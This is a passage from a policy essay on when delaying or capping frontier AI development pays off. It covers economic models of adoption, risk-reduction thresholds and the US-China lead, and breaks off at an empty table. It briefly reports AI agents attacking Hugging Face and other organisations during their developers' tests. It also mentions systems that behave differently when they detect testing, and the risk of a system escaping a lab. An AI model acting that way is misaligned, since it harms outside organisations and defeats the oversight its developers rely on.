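A limit also causes irreversible losses. In the AI example, an expected 5.4 is lost in the first period, and lifting the limit later does not recover it. Some of the people who would have benefited may have died by then.

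Money spent on enforcing a limit may also be impossible to recover. The OECD notes that the cost of a policy can be irreversible when it pays for equipment with only one use. The economist Charles Kolstad, cited by Gollier and colleagues, made the same point about pollution. A country that installs pollution-control equipment and then learns that the damage is small can't quickly convert that investment to another use. Similarly, if a government installed inference-only chips in its data centres instead of ordinary AI chips, and AI proved safe, companies would have to buy new hardware before training could resume.

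A rule can also outlast its purpose because the people who run or benefit from it defend it. If r is the chance that the limit stays in place in the second period even though everyone has learned that AI is safe, the limit is worth 5.4 × (1 − r) when learning is certain. If r is 50%, the chance of learning needed to justify the limit doubles from 15% to 30%. If r is above 85%, scaling now is better than the limit even if people are certain to learn the truth. A credible way to end the limit is therefore worth as much as a large improvement in research.

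The mere prospect of regulation can also slow innovation. Galasso and Luo, whom Gans cites in the work on AI adoption discussed below, found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% when it looked as if makers might face wider legal liability.

### Knowledge that comes from building

In Arrow and Fisher's model, waiting has option value because the information arrives whatever the owner does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, people get the information only by developing, which strengthens the case for some development now. For example, an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed off California. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting any of it down, and Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more often the relevant kind for environmental harm.

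Even when learning requires developing AI, a small amount of development may be enough. Suppose AI developers run a pilot in the first period at a tenth of full scale, and the pilot yields 0.6 if AI is safe. The pilot's value depends on how much it reveals and how much damage it can do.

| What the pilot reveals | Loss during the pilot if AI is dangerous | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth | 10 | 4.9 |
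| A tenth of dangers | 10 | 0.1 |
| The whole truth | 100 | −4.1 |

If the pilot reveals everything and does only a tenth of the damage, it is better than waiting unless the chance of learning without it is above about 91%. If it detects only a tenth of dangers, the best option is to continue it at the same small scale, which is worth at most a tenth as much as scaling up now. If a single escaped system can cause the whole loss, the pilot is a disaster however much people learn from it.

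A cautious regulator should therefore allow pilots where the damage grows with scale, such as a limited release to companies whose mistakes can be corrected. The argument does not apply to a training run that may produce an uncontrollable system, because a single such model can be enough to cause severe damage.

### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have built formal models of how fast society should adopt AI when it may be harmful. They reach different conclusions largely because they assume different ways of learning.

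Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the news arrives at a random time, even if nobody has adopted it, and some of the sectors that did adopt it cannot switch back. Quiet years make a disaster less likely. If the chance was μ at the start, and news of a real danger would arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance after t years without bad news is

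μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ).

In their example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, and if the danger is real, news of it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without such news and 3% after 40. The damage in a sector would be one to five times its output, and half of the sectors that had adopted the technology could not switch back. The best plan starts adoption in the least dangerous sectors and speeds it up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

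Faster improvement favours slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage is small compared with the output, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

The figure of 60 years is sensitive to the assumptions. The model discounts future output by 4% a year and requires the technology to improve more slowly than that. As the two rates get closer, the best level of adoption falls towards zero, and the example's 3.8% is already very close. The example also gives little support to a short interim limit, which would need much faster learning. News takes 20 years to arrive on average in the example, so three quiet years would lower the chance of disaster only from 20% to about 18%. If news took two years on average, they would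 lower it to 5%.

Companies in this model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax can slow them down but cannot change which sectors adopt first, whereas barring only the most harmful uses until a set date can. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might provide information, but leave that possibility to later work.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, takes up this possibility in a model with two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Nobody learns anything without adoption, and full adoption reveals the whole truth. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the chance of harm and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse adoption,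 adopting fully now is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

because it continues in the second period only if no harm has appeared. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%. One who learns by adopting accepts a chance of up to 39%.

If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning brings the best choices for optimists and pessimists closer together. With the same figures, it lowers the best share to adopt in the first period from 100% to 69% for a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20%, and raises it from zero to 47% for one who puts the chance at 26%. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which information comes from research alone, as in the model by Acemoglu and Lensman.

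| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if reversible | Effect on early adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By adopting AI | Speeds it up | Slows optimists, may speed up pessimists |
| In the laboratory | None | Slows optimists, no effect on pessimists |

Gans expects laboratory learning to work well when the real world behaves like the laboratory, as in drug testing or building safety. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A trial might show that AI demotivates students by making coursework too easy, but miss the new ways of teaching that develop over several years. Systems that can detect when they are being tested create a similar problem, because they may behave differently in use.

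But Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and in the reversible case the damage stops when adoption stops. The advice to adopt faster does not apply to a harm that leaves nobody able to act on what they have learned. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* more narrowly recommends small experiments, instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited.

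In both models, the regulator knows how people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, drop this assumption. In their model, a company learns privately about its technology, and the regulator does not know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything. Development is irreversible, and at any level of confidence the company wants to go further than the regulator does. They look for the rule that guarantees the best result under the worst possible learning process.

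Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule combines a fixed fee at the start, no extra charge for each further step, and a hard ceiling on development. Below the ceiling, the company is free to react to bad news. If it decides to stop, the regulator would also want to stop, because the company is keener to continue than the regulator is. The ceiling protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the absence of a disaster keeps the company just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if it had the same information. Under a tax that rises steadily with development but has no ceiling, there is no limit to how bad the result can be. When regulators learn more themselves, they should adjust the ceiling based on their own confidence, not the company's.

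In a later model from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), the company learns both by developing the technology and by waiting. The best rule in this model is a speed limit, which sets how far the technology may advance by each date and changes as the regulator learns. Under the model's assumptions, of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to replace partway through. A company therefore cannot gain by rushing or stalling to influence later rules. A training cap that rises in steps, like the gradual rise Stein-Perlman suggested for ending a cap, has the same form.

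These results support a ceiling as a form of regulation but do not show where to set one. The models have one company and perfect enforcement, so they leave out rivals and secret training runs. They also evaluate rules only by the worst case, a weakness they share with maximin. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide the level of the limit, who sets it and how to enforce it.

### What today's models can teach

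Whether a limit on building stronger models is worthwhile depends largely on how much researchers can learn from existing ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks they can learn much more now than in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls present models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

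This is one executive's judgement, and the evidence for testing it is limited. Anthropic's experiment with Claude-based agents suggests that safety research on existing models can move quickly, but no experiment on today's models can prove that a technique will work on stronger ones.

Amodei's own example involves learning through use, which is tolerable only while the resulting accidents stay small. During a test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The attack showed how agents can behave in large groups, and researchers can now study that behaviour without building anything stronger. But Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

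Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the 2023 letter premature in hindsight. Writing in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they observed that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. However, a good outcome is weak evidence that a risk was worth taking, because someone who accepts a 10% chance of a terrible loss will avoid that loss nine times out of ten.

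A pause can give researchers time to make dangerous systems safe as well as to identify them. In a second essay two months later, Amodei rejected the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build it. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension of the 2026 model, in which a harmful technology can become safe over time, but more slowly the further it has scaled. In the worked example, suppose safety research during the first period would make half of the dangerous systems safe. The limit is then worth 5.7 if people learn the truth and 0.7 if they do not. The limit is better than scaling now if the chance of learning is above 2%. The threshold is 15% when the pause only provides information.

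We will probably learn less from each additional year of waiting than from the one before. If research on existing models has a 40% chance each year of settling whether the next generation is safe, the total chance rises to 64% after two years and 78% after three. The third year adds 14 percentage points, about a third of what the first year added, but may forgo just as much benefit. This favours Amodei's approach, in which training continues at a slower pace, over a long halt, because somewhat stronger models give researchers something new to study. He still considers an outright pause undesirable and infeasible.

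Gans argues that anyone who delays AI in order to learn must make sure the learning happens. That requires researchers with access to the models, computing power and permission to run tests. OpenAI's September pause, which covered evaluation as well as training, did not allow such tests on its most capable models.

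## How much risk a delay must remove to repay its cost

A delay is worth the benefits that people lose while it lasts if

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss in a catastrophe) > (benefits forgone).

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, not just on how large the risk is. Halving a 2% risk may justify a year's delay, but a 20% risk is no reason to wait if waiting won't reduce it.

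### The calculation for people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent all these deaths from the day of its release, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Each percentage point of the risk of catastrophe then equals 82 million expected deaths, so a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay must cut the risk by about 0.07 points.

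More exactly, let p₀ be the risk if AI is released now and p₁ the risk after the delay. If m is the share of people who die during the delay and s is the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, the delay pays when

p₀ − p₁ > m × s × (1 − p₁).

The last factor is there because AI saves nobody if its release ends in catastrophe. If the risk after the delay is still 20%, the delay must have reduced it by about 0.6 percentage points, rather than 0.73.

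Several of these assumptions probably overstate the harm of delay. Cures take time to test and distribute, so deaths would not stop at once. A limit may also delay the cures by less time than it lasts. In the earlier example, a three-year pause followed by rapid catch-up delayed the stronger system by less than five months.

The calculation also counts every death equally, though most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI gave each of them ten more years, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person. If we count years instead of lives, the required fall in risk is a quarter as large, about 0.18 points. But if AI could restore the old to youth and let them live for centuries, they would lose about as much as anyone else by dying too soon, and the required fall would again be 0.73 points.

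### Counting future generations

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, while a year's delay would hardly affect them. If ten future lives are at stake for every person now alive, and each counts equally, the loss is 11 times as large and the required reduction in risk drops to 0.07 points. With a hundred future lives per living person, the required reduction is 0.007 points.

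This apparent case for almost any delay leaves out other threats to humanity. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most of them, including dangers from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to these other threats, and to raise it otherwise. Suppose other threats have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and AI would remove them. To offset this, a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, no matter how many future people are counted.

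| Lives at stake | Required fall in risk, no other threats | Required fall if AI would end a 0.1% yearly threat |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.73 points | 0.83 points |
| Ten future lives for each person alive | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| A hundred future lives for each person alive | 0.007 | 0.11 |

Someone who gives great weight to the future should therefore spend little time on this year's death toll and a great deal on whether delay makes human survival more likely.

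### Wealth, longer lives and acceptable risk

Lives saved are only part of what AI might bring. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society runs it, and each year carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so v is about 6. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

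δ × v < 10%.

As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how people value gains and also affects the case for early caution. When γ is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a fixed ceiling.

If δ is 1%, society should run AI until v reaches 10.

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
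|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, society should not run AI at all in any of these cases, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones chose both risk figures only for illustration, so the lesson is how sharply the answer changes between them.

In the second model, society either releases AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction, or never releases it and grows at 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without a medical benefit that halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

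| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is worth little more than 10% growth. On the model's scale, a year of life today is worth 6 and can never be worth more than 7, so unlimited consumption can improve a year by only a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that improvement. Longer life has no such limit, because each added year is worth at least 6. Extinction takes away years of life, so gains in life expectancy directly offset that loss.

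Giving more weight to the distant future strengthens both effects. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. Jones measures welfare by adding up everyone's years of life, so a world with twice the life expectancy and the same number of births counts as twice as good. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which implies a lower acceptable risk than the table shows.

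These limits apply to a choice between having AI now and never having it. The same model gives a different threshold for someone who can wait a year. With Jones's main discount rate, infinite consumption and a small remaining risk, a year's delay at γ = 2 is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to 0.7 points. With γ close to 1, it is 1.9 points in both cases. A planner who would take a 30% risk rather than give up AI forever should therefore wait a year to reduce that risk by a single point. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's work to pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pause is best for some of the values tested.

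### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Jones compares growth with an otherwise safe world, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If each level of technology carries some yearly risk, the total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level. A society that spends 50 years at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk has about a 5% chance of disaster in that time. Moving twice as fast cuts that to about 2.5%. Stopping is the worst choice in the long run, because any constant yearly risk eventually makes disaster nearly certain.

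Speed helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can produce one, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk then rises before it falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their main model, risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In an illustration with γ at 1.5 and a yearly risk of 0.1% today, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ahead ten years in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

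That gain is modest, and it comes from speeding up all technology equally. A limit on AI slows one technology while vaccine and safety research continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back a dangerous technology while encouraging protective ones may reduce risk more than any change in overall speed. In another of their examples, protective measures improve by a fixed amount each year however fast technology moves, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. AI safety research fits this example to the extent that its progress depends on the passage of time, and fits the main model to the extent that it depends on having better AI.

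The danger may also come from introducing a new system rather than from living with it. If each new system is a separate gamble with fixed odds, building systems faster brings the gambles forward without changing the total risk. Delay then helps only if it improves the odds. The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting technological development in general, but it doesn't show that the current pace of frontier AI is below that rate.

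### Fast development and a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never building it, releasing it increases their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the risk must be below 33%.

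Waiting can be better than either choice if safety work reduces the risk. Let p be the initial risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. The best delay in years is

T = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the result is negative. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400, and an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, T is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for many combinations, including these:

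| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When the initial risk is high, the longest delays are justified if safety work progresses at a slow or moderate pace. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if the work achieves almost nothing, waiting is usually pointless.

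Bostrom then lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, that system is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once it exists, risk falls at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, then more slowly. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause once the system exists lasts about four months. If society could also shorten the five years of development, the best release date would be 3.7 years earlier than without any acceleration or pause. Bostrom calls this pattern "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is a reason to avoid an early cap on training and to hold back deployment briefly once the system exists.

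The recommendation assumes that a system is safe until its release. But the AI models that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests. If a system can escape or take control of a laboratory before deployment, waiting to deploy it is dangerous too, and more of the safety work has to be done before the system exists. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may not have a single launch date, but he still expects his main considerations to apply.

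The best delay also depends heavily on the model's death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 gives people the right average number of remaining years, but it means that 2.5% of them die in the first year, more than three times the actual 0.73%. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.73% in the formula raises the best delay from eight months to almost 12 years. The right figure is somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive would rise during those years, but it is still much closer to a decade than to a few months.

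People who are old, ill or poor gain more from an early release, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. But if a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, the best delay is significantly longer. Bostrom rejects that view because much of what makes old age unattractive today is poor health, which superintelligence might cure.

He leaves future generations out of the calculation. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead takes humanity's survival as the goal. As Bostrom describes the model, humanity should stop waiting when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from other threats. If other threats pose a 0.1% yearly risk and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting should end after about 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%. Even so, Binder was surprised at how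 easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Other critics object that a society should not decide its whole future based on the interests of people now living. Defenders reply that governments rarely give much weight to people not yet conceived. Bostrom says his results don't support any particular policy on their own. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come so early that people refuse to pause again when it would help, or it could become a permanent ban.

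### Unbounded losses and unbounded benefits

All these calculations multiply a probability by a finite loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed, in work on climate change, that the expected loss can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. When people estimate the range of possible outcomes from a short record, they also have to allow for error in that estimate. The resulting distribution has fat tails, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. If the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite.

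Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and that each further tenfold fall is a fifth as likely as the one before. With γ at 2, the loss from a tenfold fall is 9 units, from a hundredfold fall 99 and from a thousandfold fall 999. Multiplied by their probabilities, these losses come to 0.09, 0.20 and 0.40. Each step adds about twice as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. On this reasoning, society should pay almost anything for a small reduction in the danger.

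William Nordhaus, who developed some of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tails must be fat enough compared with people's aversion to loss. In the example, if each fall were a twentieth as likely as the last instead of a fifth, each step would add only about half as much as the one before and the total would be finite. The theorem also requires the harm to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this implausible, because people would then have to spend without limit to avert even a tiny chance of a civilisation-ending event, such as an asteroid strike. Societies can also notice a disaster developing and respond. Weitzman accepted that putting a limit on the loss makes the answer finite, but he argued that the answer then depends heavily on a limit nobody knows how to set.

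Nordhaus's last point is weaker for a sudden loss of control over AI than for a slowly warming climate. His point about unlimited harm is stronger, because the loss from extinction is limited to everything people have. In Jones's models, death counts as zero, so the worst possible loss is the value of the lives that end. An infinite loss requires either infinitely many future people or lives infinitely worse than death.

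When γ is 1 or below, the same reasoning makes infinite consumption infinitely valuable. Jones finds that society should then accept any risk of extinction short of certainty, a conclusion he considers unappealing. If AI has some chance of an infinitely good result and some chance of an infinitely bad one, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined and so can't support any policy.

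Losses and benefits are not always symmetrical, though. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling but no floor, so only losses can be unbounded; when γ is below 1, the reverse is true. The conclusion then comes from the choice of a formula for extreme outcomes, and nobody has observed how people value those. The possibility of an infinite loss also doesn't establish that a delay would make it less likely. It is more informative to set finite limits on the best and worst outcomes and check whether the decision changes as those limits move.

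### The inputs that reverse the answer

Take a risk of 5% that falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay removes 0.5 points. If AI would prevent all deaths at once and only people now alive count, the delay has to remove 0.70 points, so it doesn't pay. Changing any one of these inputs can reverse the answer:

| Input | Starting value | A year's delay pays if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe on release now | 5% | Above about 7% |
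| Yearly fall in that risk, relative to its level | 10% | Above about 14% |
| Share of deaths that AI would prevent at once | 100% | Below about 70% |
| Years gained per death prevented, if a catastrophe costs 40 years per person | 40 | Below about 29 |
| Total weight of future generations, compared with people now alive | 0 | Above about 40% |

All five thresholds are well within the range of reasonable opinion. Expert estimates of the risk differ by far more than the gap between 5% and 7%, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces it. The share of deaths prevented at once would probably be far below 70%, since even Bostrom expects medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence to need long trials and more time to spread worldwide. On that point alone, the starting case overstates the harm of delay. How much weight to give future generations is a moral judgement,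 and even a modest weight would change the result.

Whether a delay is justified can also depend on γ. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical gains, a year's delay that cuts the risk by 0.5 points is justified at γ = 2 but not at γ close to 1. If AI also halves the death rate, the same delay is no longer justified at γ = 2.

Side effects can turn a worthwhile delay into a harmful one. If a compute overhang raised the risk from the eventual release by half a percentage point, it would cancel the safety gain in the starting case. Giving future generations more weight would not then justify the delay, because that weight would multiply a risk reduction of zero.

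## Rivals that do not join

A limit delays the danger less if some developers keep going. Suppose a leading developer is 12 months away from building a dangerous system and a rival is seven months behind. If the leader stops for a year and the rival keeps up its old pace, the rival builds the system first, after 19 months. The leader has given up a year of progress to delay the danger by seven months. The first developer to have the system is also one that chose not to stop and may be less careful in other ways.

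This can happen within one country. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so nobody wants to slow down first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Work can also move abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew in 2025 from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. An American company could likewise train in a country without a cap, unless the cap at home also covered its work overseas.

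### How far behind Chinese developers are

Most of the debate is about China. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk combined several estimates to work out how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It started from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

That average comes from models' release dates and test scores, and both can mislead. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag. Public tests may also overstate Chinese models' abilities. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle, who found a lag of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.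 But the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of the leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level is a forecast, and it equals the measured lag only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did.

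The Institute for Progress estimated how large the lead would be if it depended only on chips. As ChinaTalk relays the estimate, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. A simple formula gives a similar answer. If R is the ratio of the two sides' compute and g is the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier, then

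lead in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g).

With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, g is 15 and the lead is about 12 months. But the compute ratio and the growth rate are both uncertain. Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the compute advantage at about nine times, which reduces the lead to under ten months. If the ratio stays at 16 but efficiency grows 10x a year, the lead is eight and a half months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a longer lead, equating a tenfold advantage with one to two years.

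Chinese developers close part of this gap through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The Institute for Progress thinks this recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares the gain to having four times as many chips, since a fourfold increase reduces a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one, which is half the gap on a multiplicative scale.

The 6.5-month figure is the least certain of the three. It is based on little evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with its own models. In one experiment, reported in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. A small model copying a much larger one may gain far more than a laboratory near the frontier copying a rival. The same article quotes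 Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan has co-written the Institute for Progress's work on pacing, so his estimate may not be independent support.

The estimate fits the observed lag of about seven months, because 13 minus 6.5 is 6.5. But if the true lag is nine months, copying recovers only four. ChinaTalk suspects that the total help is larger than 6.5 months, because followers also buy older training data cheaply, hear about new techniques and sometimes steal secrets. Epoch AI gives an example of catching up from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. If the lag is nine months and the total help is worth more than 6.5, Chinese developers would be over 15 months behind without that help, which is more than the compute gap explains.

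### What a stop does to the lead

Let s be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's continuing to advance. If the leader stops for d months, the follower keeps moving at (1 − s) of its usual speed, and the lead shrinks by

d × (1 − s).

Starting from a lead of seven months, a six-month stop has these effects:

| Share of progress that depends on the leader (s) | Lead lost | Lead left | Length of stop that would use up the lead |
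|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| 1 | None | 7 months | No stop is long enough |

A slowdown costs proportionately less. Halving the leader's speed for a year costs as much of the lead as stopping for six months.

Nobody knows s, and the finding that distillation closes half the gap is consistent with more than one value. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13 months behind on their own resources and distillation cuts that to 6.5. After a six-month American stop, they would be seven months behind on their own resources. If distillation always halves the gap, they would end up 3.5 months behind, a gain of three months, so s is 0.5. If it instead always cuts the gap by 6.5 months, they would end up half a month behind, a gain of six months, so s is 0.

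The value of s probably also changes during a stop. At first the follower can still learn from models the leader has released, so it may hardly slow down. Later it has less left to copy, and nothing once it has caught up. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to truly surpass Claude.

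In both versions of the example, the follower takes the lead only after making up the full 13 months with its own resources. That might take longer if its researchers also depend on American ideas, or less time if AI speeds up their research. Once overtaken, the former leader could do some copying itself, since most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models.

American companies are trying to end distillation. Ending it would increase the lead but reduce s. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences eventually raised the lead to 13 months and reduced s to 0, a six-month stop would leave a lead of seven months, compared with four months with today's lead and an s of 0.5. In either case, a stop of a little over a year would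 use up the lead.

### Restricting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two kinds of US rules. One restricts what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it. The other lets research continue but makes companies hold finished models back for longer.

Restricting compute shortens the lead less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American research compute shortens the lead by about 3.25 months, and giving up three quarters of it would shorten the lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such a restriction would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

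Parrack thinks the United States can cap the compute used for research and keep deploying AI without giving up its main advantage, a lead of several years in compute. In this view, its lead of a few months in research matters less. The chips would still be available if the government later decided to speed up again. This argument is weaker if AI research becomes self-sustaining, because a rival that reached that point first might pull ahead before the United States could move its chips back to research.

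A release delay works differently because the leader's internal models keep improving. Suppose companies hold models for an extra d months and the follower learns only from released models. The lead between released models shrinks by d(1 − s), as before, but the lead that includes internal models grows by d × s. With ChinaTalk's figures of seven and nine months, a six-month delay gives:

| s | Lead between released models | Lead including internal models |
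|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 15 months |

A newspaper comparing the models on sale might therefore report that China was catching up while the actual gap widened. The gain shrinks if rivals steal models or learn the methods from people who move between companies. A release delay also does not affect the feedback loop inside the laboratory.

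### One company, one country or two

A company can limit itself without anyone's permission, but other companies can overtake it within months. A law covering every American developer solves this problem domestically but doesn't bind foreign rivals. An agreement with China would cover the largest of these rivals, but inspection would be much more difficult.

| Who accepts the limit | Who can still overtake | What others must be able to check | Role of chip controls |
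|---|---|---|---|
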